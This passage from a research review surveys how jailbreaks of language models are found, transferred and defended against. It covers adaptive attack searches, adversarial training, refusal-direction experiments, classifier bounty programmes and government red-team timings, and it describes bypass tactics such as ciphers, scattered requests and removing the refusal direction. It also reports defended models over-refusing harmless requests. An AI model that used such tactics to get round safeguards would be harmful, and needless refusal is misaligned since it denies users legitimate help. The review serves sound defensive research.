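| Calendar | Plain-language revision with a critic model | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Search for random-looking strings | 98.6% | 0% |

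The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%. Training almost completely stopped the random-looking strings from working, even in the calendar scenario, which had not appeared in the training data. But it had hardly any effect on the branching search in that scenario. The search also needed no more attempts than before, and found its best text for the calendar in 2,160 queries, compared with 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

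An attacker who can choose among methods will use the one that works, so the 94.6% matters more than the average. The 18% and the 94.6% do not measure quite the same thing, because the stored prompts covered five tools and contained many different planted texts, while the new searches covered two scenarios and counted only the best text from each. Even so, Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new searches.

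Gemini 2.5 was more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. They suspect that this partly hid the benefit of training against plain-language attacks. But the comparison may also overstate the benefit of training, because the training attacks came from the same three search methods as the test attacks. An unfamiliar method might have succeeded more often.

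In the calendar scenario, adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information helped far more than training alone. With the warning, the branching search succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 and 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which had no special training, so most of the improvement from 94.6% came from the warning. Such a warning can interfere when a user wants to share private data, and Shi and colleagues think it may work less well against attacks that take several steps. Because they consider a complete list of attacks "intractable", they recommend several layers of defence around a trained model.

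A new search isn't always the harder test. In a comparison of eight added defences under three search methods, the new search did at least as well as attacks reused from the undefended model in 16 of the 24 combinations. It did worse in the other eight, perhaps because of something like the gradient masking seen in image classifiers. A developer therefore needs to run both tests and rely on whichever result is worse for the defence.

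### Twenty rounds with human attackers

Each new search also produces examples for another round of training. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when people search for a model's mistakes over many rounds. The model read a paragraph and decided whether a given sentence followed from it, so the attacks were not jailbreaks. Paid workers wrote sentences to make the model answer wrongly, and other workers checked that the intended answers were right.

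The researchers used only ten paragraphs, so that the model could improve quickly. One group of workers wrote sentences with no model to test them on. A second group tried to fool a model that never changed. A third group tried to fool a model that, after each round, trained on all the sentences the group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 sentences a round for 20 rounds.

Workers fooled the updated model less and less often, while their success rate against the fixed model stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that new mistakes in the updated model became harder to find, because the steady rate against the fixed model shows that the workers had not become worse at finding mistakes.

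Experts then wrote a separate test of about 1,000 sentences on the same ten paragraphs. The model trained on the third group's sentences got 84.4% right and made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the model trained on ordinary sentences got about 79% right. Ordinary sentences gave better results for the first four rounds, so a study that stopped there would have reached the opposite conclusion. Wallace and colleagues found that the sentences written against the updated model were more varied and became more complex over the rounds.

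People scored 93.2% on the expert test, so a clear gap remained even after about 700 training examples per paragraph. The many rounds of attack also improved the models only on those paragraphs. On two outside sets of similar questions, all the models did about as well as the one the researchers had started with.

### How long it takes to find a failure

When the success rate is low, attackers may need only slightly more time to find a successful attack, or they may need much more. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, measured this time directly. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that filtered the output of a story-writing model. The classifier had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt, and an attack succeeded if the classifier allowed one through.

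The researchers trained the classifier in three rounds, adding a different kind of attack each time. Contractors first wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. A language model then paraphrased examples like these to produce 12,514 more. Finally, contractors wrote 4,904 using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The training set stayed the same size because the researchers removed an ordinary example for each attack they added.

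| Contractors' method | Average time to find a failure, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training on almost 19,000 attacks roughly doubled the work needed to find another successful one. A contractor using the tool still needed only 26 minutes to find one after training, a rate of more than two an hour. Finding one by hand before training had taken 20 minutes, so the tool offset much of the gain from training.

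An ordinary test on randomly sampled stories would not have shown the improvement. Of 2,447 injuries from such stories, the classifier let through two both before and after the training. Ziegler and colleagues had set it to be very cautious, so it also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. That share hardly changed with training, so the extra protection did not come from blocking more continuations.

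The remaining failures also seemed milder, more often implying an injury than describing one. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that most of the remaining weaknesses had been there all along and that training created few new ones.

However, the researchers produced more serious failures than the contractors had when they used the tool themselves, partly, they think, because they had different ideas about where to look. The doubling of time therefore applies to the contractors, who had also written the attacks used in training. Another group of attackers might have found the classifier easier to beat.

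### When people replace automated attacks

The choice of attacker can change the result far more than it did for Redwood's classifier. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues compared human attackers with automated ones on four defences for a language model from 2024. They gave professional testers up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests and let them converse with the model. Up to three testers could try each request. Human reviewers and an AI judge then checked the apparent successes.

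In the automated result, a request counts as broken if any of six attack methods succeeded. The figure for Cygnet, a commercial system, instead comes from its developers' own paper.

| Defence | Automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 70.4% |

Three of the defences had looked strong, but people broke each of them on at least half of the requests. Successful conversations took 13 to 17 minutes on average. Automated attacks also gave a misleading ranking of the defences, since Cygnet did better than RR against them but worse against people.

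The comparison replaces programs with people and single prompts with conversations of several messages, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two columns. They also left out defences trained against one particular attack method and included others, such as some that change how a model represents harmful material internally, so the study is only indirect evidence about attack collections. But it does show that a low success rate means little when the attacks in the test leave out something real users can easily do, such as reply to the model.

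### Training an attacker and a defender together

Human testers are expensive, so several groups have automated the whole cycle for language models. One model rewrites harmful requests to get past the defender, and the defender learns to refuse the rewritten requests while still answering harmless ones. Both are trained by reinforcement learning. *MAGIC* (2026) describes a scheme in which the attacker stays frozen while the defender learns, and then the attacker learns to beat the new defender, so the stock of attacks never gets far out of date.

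Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that training the attacker and defender in turns is inefficient and can be unstable, so they update both models together. They reward the attacker for getting a harmful request answered or a harmless one refused. If they rewarded it for anything that lowered the defender's reward, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish. They report that their defender resisted strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models.

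*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares a defender trained on fixed attacks with one trained against an attacker that kept improving. The first quickly reached almost perfect scores against the attacks it was trained on but did poorly on attacks from other sources. The second started out worse, improved steadily and ended up more robust.

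The attacker in *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had no examples of jailbreaks to copy and had to discover its own. The researchers trained a defender with 8 billion parameters on about 800 of the resulting attacks, together with plain harmful requests and harmless ones. They then ran five published attack methods that neither model had seen in training. To score the results, they used

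$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

where r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is. A refusal scores 0 and a fully detailed harmful answer scores 1. The average score across the five methods fell by 43.2%, so protection did spread to unfamiliar methods. An otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed attack family did not generalise in this way.

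PAIR, one of the five methods, uses each refusal to revise its prompt. Its score fell by 20% to 28%, less than the average. Stored PAIR attacks from a standard set, made for other models, had a 0% success rate against the same defender. Some of those attacks might have failed against this model even without the training, and the two tests used different judges, but the gap is similar to the one between stored and new attacks on Gemini. On one of the two sets of test requests, translated requests became more successful after the training, with their score rising from 0.040 to 0.115.

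The defender in *CHASE* also became less useful. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. It also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that involved fiction or role play, which resemble the disguises the attacker had learned to use. These losses occurred even though Markasserithodi and colleagues trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in the final stage.

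Joint training can also reduce the variety of the attacks it produces. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained attackers that transferred well to other models and defenders that did competitively on standard tests. But the attackers' prompts became less varied as training went on. An attacker rewarded only for success gains little from trying other tactics once it has found one that works. Two recent techniques for preserving variety did not solve the problem, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the defender may be less robust to other kinds of attack as a result. Joint training can therefore add thousands of new attacks to a collection while exploring only a few tactics, much as the Go attackers kept finding new versions of the same ring.

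## Experiments on whether different attacks share a cause

Jailbreaks that look nothing alike may still work by disturbing the same process inside a model. If so, a developer could protect that process without needing a complete list of attacks. If each tactic instead exploits its own weakness, the developer has to find the weaknesses one at a time. Several research groups have investigated this question by studying what changes inside a model when a jailbreak works.

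A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which its layers update one after another. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Researchers can measure how far a prompt moves the activations in a given direction, and they can add or subtract the direction while the model runs to see whether its answer changes.

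### Undoing one jailbreak with the direction of another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, applied 26 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they ran 282 of the requests through the model twice, with and without the jailbreak, and recorded the activations a in a middle layer at the end of the request. The average difference is the jailbreak's direction:

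$$v_j = \frac{1}{282}\sum_{i=1}^{282}\big[a(\text{request}_i \text{ with jailbreak } j) - a(\text{request}_i)\big]$$

The researchers then took 20 successful prompts of each jailbreak type and had the model answer them again while they subtracted one of these directions at every token. The starting success rate in this table is therefore 100%. Most of the tests used a direction from one type of jailbreak against prompts of another type, and the figures are averages over all the directions.

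| Model | Jailbreak direction subtracted | Random direction subtracted | Jailbreak direction without its harm component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 56.5% | 39.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.1% | 61.3% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 71.4% | 6.6% |

One direction came from odd-looking strings of text found by search. Subtracting it stopped every jailbreak tested, including those in ordinary language, on the three models where the researchers tried it. Subtracting random directions of the same size left more than half of the jailbreaks working, so noise alone does not explain the result.

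To find out what the jailbreaks had in common, Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the same words. Successful jailbreaks made most of the models represent a request as less harmful. When they removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak directions, subtracting those directions worked much less well on every model except MPT, as the last column shows. Reduced harmfulness therefore seems to be a large part of what the jailbreaks share, but not all of it. The size of the reduction also predicted success poorly. On Qwen, one jailbreak succeeded about 96% of the time with only a small reduction.

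A simpler explanation could also account for part of the result. The jailbreak directions point away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one shifts the model's representation of any prompt toward "harmful". Adding the harmfulness direction itself made models refuse even harmless questions. The experiment is good evidence that one change can undo many jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they all work in the same way. The change also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, by 16 percentage points for Qwen, which had the best protection, and by at most 2.8 for the Vicuna and MPT models.

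The study left out jailbreaks that use certain codes and those that take several messages. The first omission matters because skilled attackers rely heavily on codes. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes a set of 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers.

### Restoring the refusal signal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues described a direction in a model's activations that affects whether it refuses requests. Subtracting this direction makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2025), Yu, Do and colleagues later asked whether ordinary jailbreaks have the same effect as subtracting it.

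They computed the direction for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, as the difference between the average activations for 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions. They then tried four kinds of attack: strings found by search, prompts that a second model revises after each failure, prompts that a program evolves by mixing and mutating earlier ones, and templates written by people. All four moved the activations away from refusal far more consistently than chance would explain.

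Next they put the refusal signal back. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the list of activations for an attacked prompt, the corrected activations are

$$h' = h - (r\cdot h)\,r + m\,r$$

where m is the average signal for harmful requests with no jailbreak. Suppose m is 8 and a jailbreak has reduced the signal to 2. The formula removes the 2, puts back the 8 and leaves every other direction alone. With this correction, all four attacks almost stopped working, and the researchers saw no loss in the quality of the model's answers.

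This result is stronger evidence than the result of subtracting a jailbreak direction, because the intervention only returns the signal to its usual level for a harmful request. The attacks evidently depended on the signal being low. But the researchers knew that every request in this test was harmful. In deployment, requests don't come labeled as harmful or harmless, and raising the signal for every prompt would block harmless requests too.

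### Detectors that miss unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether each attack would succeed. A linear probe adds up the activations with fixed weights, while a non-linear probe, such as a small neural network, can also respond to combinations of them.

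The researchers trained ten versions of each probe on the ten most successful attack methods, leaving out a different method each time. They tested each version on the omitted method.

| Model | Familiar attacks | Missing attack, linear probe | Missing attack, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | at least 70% | 47% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | over 80% | 62% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | over 80% | 64% | 55% |
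| Ministral 8B | over 80% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | at least 70% | 41% | 51% |

Guessing would be right half the time on the balanced data used for familiar attacks. On an attack method left out of training, most probes did little better than that, or worse. The probes on Ministral, a model without special safety training, were the exception. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different attacks exploit distinct features of a prompt.

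The neural network did no better than the linear probe on attacks left out of training. The evidence that the features are non-linear comes mainly from another experiment, which used the probes to change the model's activations. On 100 plain harmful requests, the share that the model answered fell from 21.0% to 15.2% with the linear probe and to 4.8% with the neural network. These requests contained no jailbreaks, so the experiment does not measure how well the change would protect against a new jailbreak.

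Accuracy may also understate how much the attacks have in common. The probes were trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, but most attacks on these models fail, and success rates differ by method. A probe might correctly rank a new attack's prompts by how likely they are to succeed, yet still misclassify some because its threshold is wrong for that attack. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

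The studies are easier to reconcile if different jailbreaks produce the same result in different ways. Role play and a nonsense string could both lower the refusal signal but leave different traces in the activations. Restoring the signal would then stop both, but a probe that had learned only the traces of role play would miss the string. Even when attacks share a cause, training on examples may not remove it. The Go attackers kept exploiting the same misjudgement about rings of stones after the defender had trained on nine versions of the attack.

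### Attacks that carry over between models

Different models can share a weakness too. By 2014, researchers had noticed that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools another. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reviews the proposed explanations, including that separately trained classifiers learn similar fragile features. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used small open models to find attack strings that also worked on large commercial ones.

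Such transfer is unreliable. Arditi and colleagues generated 100 strings for one small model and found one that worked especially well across many harmful requests, but they had difficulty finding strings that also worked on other models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes transfer as inconsistent, especially against models with extensive safety training.

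To see what predicts it, Angell and colleagues ran 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests against 20 open models, and collected ten responses to each prompt. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by its average score over the ten responses. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others with the most similar activations. The models' similarity is then

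$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour pairs that both models list}}{\text{neighbour pairs that either model lists}}$$

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer by this measure, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

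The researchers then made some models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. Training a Qwen model to imitate a Gemma model raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked better on the original. This suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer. An attacker could therefore prepare a substitute for a commercial model without sending the commercial model any harmful requests.

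Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested whether attack strings found by search carry over from one request to another. For each of four models, they made 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every string on the other 99 requests. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a string carried over. How far the string pushed activations away from the refusal direction mattered most. This push, the request's own refusal signal and shifts in other directions together explained 19% to 69% of the variation, depending on the model. When the researchers changed the search to favour a larger push, the best setting raised the success rate on one model from 1.4% to 2.1%. The push therefore seems to be a cause of success, although most strings still failed.

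Some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others, so a developer who stores only successful attempts may throw away useful attacks. Strings made for a Llama model that was hard to attack also worked better on an easier Qwen model than strings made for the Qwen model did on the Llama model. If this is common, the developer of a well-defended model will learn less from attacks on weaker models than other developers could learn from attacks on its model.

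When attacks transfer between models, an attack found on one can work against many systems. Attackers can also search for attacks on a model they run themselves, where no provider sees the failed attempts. Defenders can use transfer too, by testing attacks that worked on other models against their own before an attacker does. This works only if developers share the attacks they find, while an attacker needs just one model similar enough to the target.

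### Training on changes inside the model

If attacks work by moving activations, a developer could train on the movements and skip the prompts. Adversarial training on text takes a lot of computing power because a program has to try many replacement tokens to find one attack. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, changed the model's embeddings instead. These are the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer. A program can nudge them by tiny amounts, much as image researchers nudge pixels:

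$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon}\; \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)$$

$$\min_\theta\;\big[-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x+\delta^*) + \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta^*)\big]$$

Here x is the embedded request, and δₜ is the change to its t-th token, limited to size ε. The first line finds the change that makes a harmful answer most likely. The second adjusts the model's parameters θ to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under that change. This method, called continuous adversarial training, sets a size limit on changes to text, which otherwise have none. But most of the changed embeddings don't correspond to real words, so a user could never type them. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the protection carries over to real prompts.

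Xhonneux and colleagues tested two versions. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful, while CAPO limits how far the model's answers drift from those of the original model. The table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests, and its last column shows the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Searched strings | Revision by a second model | Prompts filled with examples | Harmless requests answered |
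|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B with CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 25% | 40% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini with CAT | 5% | 40% | 0% | 65% |
| Phi-3 Mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 17.5% | 90% |

None of these attacks had appeared in training, so the protection spread to real prompts. In a control experiment, similar training without the changes to the embeddings gave almost no protection. But CAT did little or nothing against plain-language revision on these two models. Gemini's training had left a similar gap between random-looking strings and plain-language attacks. With only 40 requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

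Xhonneux and colleagues compared CAT with R2D2, an older method that trains on a regularly updated pool of attack strings found by search. R2D2 required about 700 times as many passes through the model as CAT. The R2D2 model also refused 23 of the 40 harmless requests. It had apparently learned to refuse blunt commands, because it would decline to tell a story when ordered to but agree when asked politely. It also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. The training requests shared a grammatical style, and the model had partly learned to refuse that style instead of harmful content.

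### Aiming at the refusal signal

Latent adversarial training changes the activations between a network's layers. In the usual version, a program searches for the change that makes one particular harmful answer most likely, then trains the model to refuse despite it. Instead of searching for a change, Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the activations for harmful requests, so the model had to learn to refuse without its main signal of harm. Training also changes this direction, so they recalculated it every four steps.

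They compared several kinds of training on Mistral 7B. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model answered.

| Training | Searched strings | Revision by a second model | Evolved prompts | Human-written | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
| Refusals of plain requests | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
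| Searched strings (R2D2) | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 80.0% |
| Changed embeddings (CAT) | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 83.6% |
| Refusal direction removed | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 88.4% |

Removing the refusal direction gave the best average protection, with no more false blocks than training on plain refusals. It needed about 2.5 passes through the model per example, compared with 22 for CAT and over 2,500 for R2D2. For this model, training on real attack strings took far more computation and protected less well than training on an internal change with no attack text. But more than a quarter of the evolved prompts still worked.

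Yu and colleagues also looked at strings that still got past a Llama model after this training. Many of them led the model to answer in another language or in very informal English. The researchers had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, which may explain why these strings still worked. They recommend using more varied instructions, so the method still depends on someone collecting the right variety of text, even if they don't have to collect attacks.

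Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that the simulated attacks are too uniform. Each step of the earlier methods produces a single change, which tends to make the model comply in one way, while real jailbreaks draw out role play, computer code and answers in many languages. Their program instead searches for several changes at once in an early layer and measures the average shift that each causes in a later layer. If these shifts are the columns c₁ to c_K of a matrix C, the program maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which satisfies

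$$\|C\|_* \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\|c_k\|$$

The two sides are equal only when all the shifts are at right angles. Two identical shifts of length 1 score about 1.41, while two at right angles score 2, so the program scores higher when it finds changes with different effects. Rewarding different effects addresses the loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when they trained an attacker and a defender together. Chen and colleagues report more varied harmful answers during training and better resistance to jailbreaks afterwards, without excessive refusals. However, the variety of a model's answers under simulated attack is only an indirect measure of the variety of tactics people will try.

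*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a defence based on a similar idea. It generates many simulated jailbroken activations without using any real jailbreaks, then trains a small added component to push such activations back towards refusal and leave harmless requests alone. On three models and six established jailbreak families, the attack success rate was mostly below 5%. The defence was trained on none of the six families, so this is better evidence of generalisation than a test on variants of stored attacks. But it does not show how well the component would work against an attacker who searches for ways around it.

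### When attackers search for a way around

Some of these studies did run new searches on the trained models. Xhonneux and colleagues used a published adaptive method that had succeeded every time against the original Phi-3 Mini, and it never succeeded after CAT or CAPO. The method came from earlier research on other models and was not designed around this defence. They also attacked the embeddings with no limit on the changes, which broke every model. This shows that the training had not simply hidden the gradients, and that the protection can fail against someone who has the model's parameters and need not respect the limit.

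Yu and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from the finished models, another attack that requires access to the parameters. On Mistral, the attack succeeded 67.2% of the time after CAT and 21.1% after training with the refusal direction removed. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reviews attacks that defeat activation-based defences by searching for harmful answers and harmless-looking activations at the same time.

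Attackers may not need that access. Li and colleagues' study included a model defended with latent adversarial training (LAT). Human testers who used only conversation broke it far more often than automated attacks did.

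## Observation of deployed systems and public tests

People attack deployed chatbots every day, using tactics they choose themselves. Records of these attacks, and tests in which outsiders attack real products, give developers the most direct evidence of how often new attacks succeed. This evidence is harder to interpret than experimental results, because nobody controls who attacks, how hard they try or what the developer changes in the meantime.

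### A detector left unchanged for nine months

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. They took about 900 of the jailbreaks from online forums and checked them by hand. The other 3,000 are simulated traffic based on 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts at random, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and added a different harmful request to each. Each of the 76 prompts appears about 40 times on average, so the collection is much less varied than its size suggests.

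A detector trained on data from the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. It still caught most of the later jailbreaks because they resembled the early ones. But different prompts had become popular, partly because developers had trained their models to resist the old ones.

Paying people to label new traffic every week would be expensive, so Piet and colleagues retrained the detector each week on its own labels. This cut the average share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly blocked, and worked as well as weekly retraining on human labels. It probably worked because new prompts were largely based on old ones. If the detector recognises most uses of a new prompt, training on those uses also teaches it the new wording.

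Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. This is true of the people who wrote these prompts, because the detector did not exist yet. Once it was in use, the assumption would soon become false, because attackers would notice which prompts failed and change them. The detector also labels its own training data, so if attackers found a prompt that it classed as harmless, the next retraining would add that prompt to the harmless examples and teach the detector to let similar ones through. The 0.3% therefore applies to people who copy and gradually modify prompts, but not to those who search for a way past the detector.

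The researchers acknowledge that labelling by the detector fails for completely new kinds of attack, so they built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt does. When a response looks harmful, a program replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others, one at a time, and counts how many kinds of harmful answer come back. A universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many different harmful requests, will produce several kinds. The monitor found attack strings that the detector had missed. However, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks even with a false alarm rate of 1%, so it is more useful for alerting human analysts than for blocking requests.

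### Classifiers trained from written rules

A developer can also generate attacks instead of waiting for people to invent them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic does this. Anthropic starts with a written list of rules, called a constitution, about what is and isn't allowed. For example, a user may ask for an explanation of high-school chemistry but not for help purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each rule. Programs then translate, paraphrase and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, and a language model generates further attacks. Anthropic trains two safety classifiers on the results. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

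To test the classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme run through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. About 183 actively took part. To earn a reward of up to $15,000, they had to find a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

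None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When an answer had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's to count, no report had more than five, and the most successful tester had six across all their reports. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a software error that a larger attack collection would not have fixed. The error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

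The system that provided this protection also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which made it unusable as a product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the human testers did not attack that version. On stored attacks that used techniques left out of its training, the later version cut the attack success rate from 86% to below 5%.

Sharma and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for the later version. Classifiers trained on more data caught more attacks at the same rate of false blocks, and adding more ways to disguise the requests generally helped. These results are direct evidence that more attack data can improve a classifier meant for deployment, although they come from a static test. The extra examples were synthetic, so the benefit did not depend on collecting more attacks from users.

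### What testers broke next

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that Anthropic found when it later tested this design again. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to answer in words that looked innocent without the question. The output classifier could not catch these disguised answers because it never received the question. The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt.

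The developers built the exchange classifier by running their ordinary input classifier on the answer as well, without training it on new examples of these attacks. Serious breaks per attempt fell by about half, which suggests that the text a classifier receives may matter as much as the number of attacks it has trained on. The comparison isn't perfect, because the new system used a larger classifier to check answers and protected a different Claude model.

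Two later versions needed less computation. In the final one, a small probe monitors the model's activations during every conversation and triggers a larger classifier when it detects something suspicious. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
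|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

Testers made nearly 1.7 million attempts in total and found 21 serious breaks. The final version had the lowest rate, with one serious break in 198,000 attempts, but one break is too few to measure a rate well. At the first system's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 serious breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate, which is better evidence of an improvement than the final version's result alone.

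Breaking the systems also took a lot of work. By the testers' own reports, four universal jailbreaks against the first system took an average of 27 hours. The only one they found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The single serious break of the final version took 30 hours and did not get answers to all eight questions.

A successful attack may also leave the attacker with a less capable model. When the researchers applied two such disguises to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The large difference between the two disguises worried them, because attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

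More skilled attackers did better than the bounty hunters. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers used an automated system to improve a weak jailbreak until it was universal. Anthropic then used the result to improve its safeguards. A jailbreak that fails on most requests can therefore still be useful to an attacker as a starting point and to a developer as a warning.

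Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their data and found that using more did not improve it. Larger classifiers in the earlier study had improved with more data, so how much another example helps seems to depend on how much the classifier can learn. The probe and the classifier worked better together than alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

### Hours of expert work

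The strongest field evidence that defences can increase the effort an attack requires comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, often in cooperation with their developers. AISI records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the older one in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, one of the topics that developers defend most heavily.

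That is roughly a fortyfold increase in effort, and a known attack was no longer enough. AISI attributes this kind of progress to additional safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Collecting attacks was therefore only one of several changes, and the two times don't measure how much it contributed.

Even seven hours is less than a working day for one expert, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. A novice would probably need far longer. The comparison covers only two systems, and AISI notes that progress can look rapid or slow depending on which systems and topics one picks.

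In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's attack team, says that breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful topics. The difference must come from the safeguards for each topic, because the model was the same. Some classifiers check only for particular topics, so they do not protect against others. A low attack success rate for biological misuse is therefore weak evidence that the model resists attacks on other topics.

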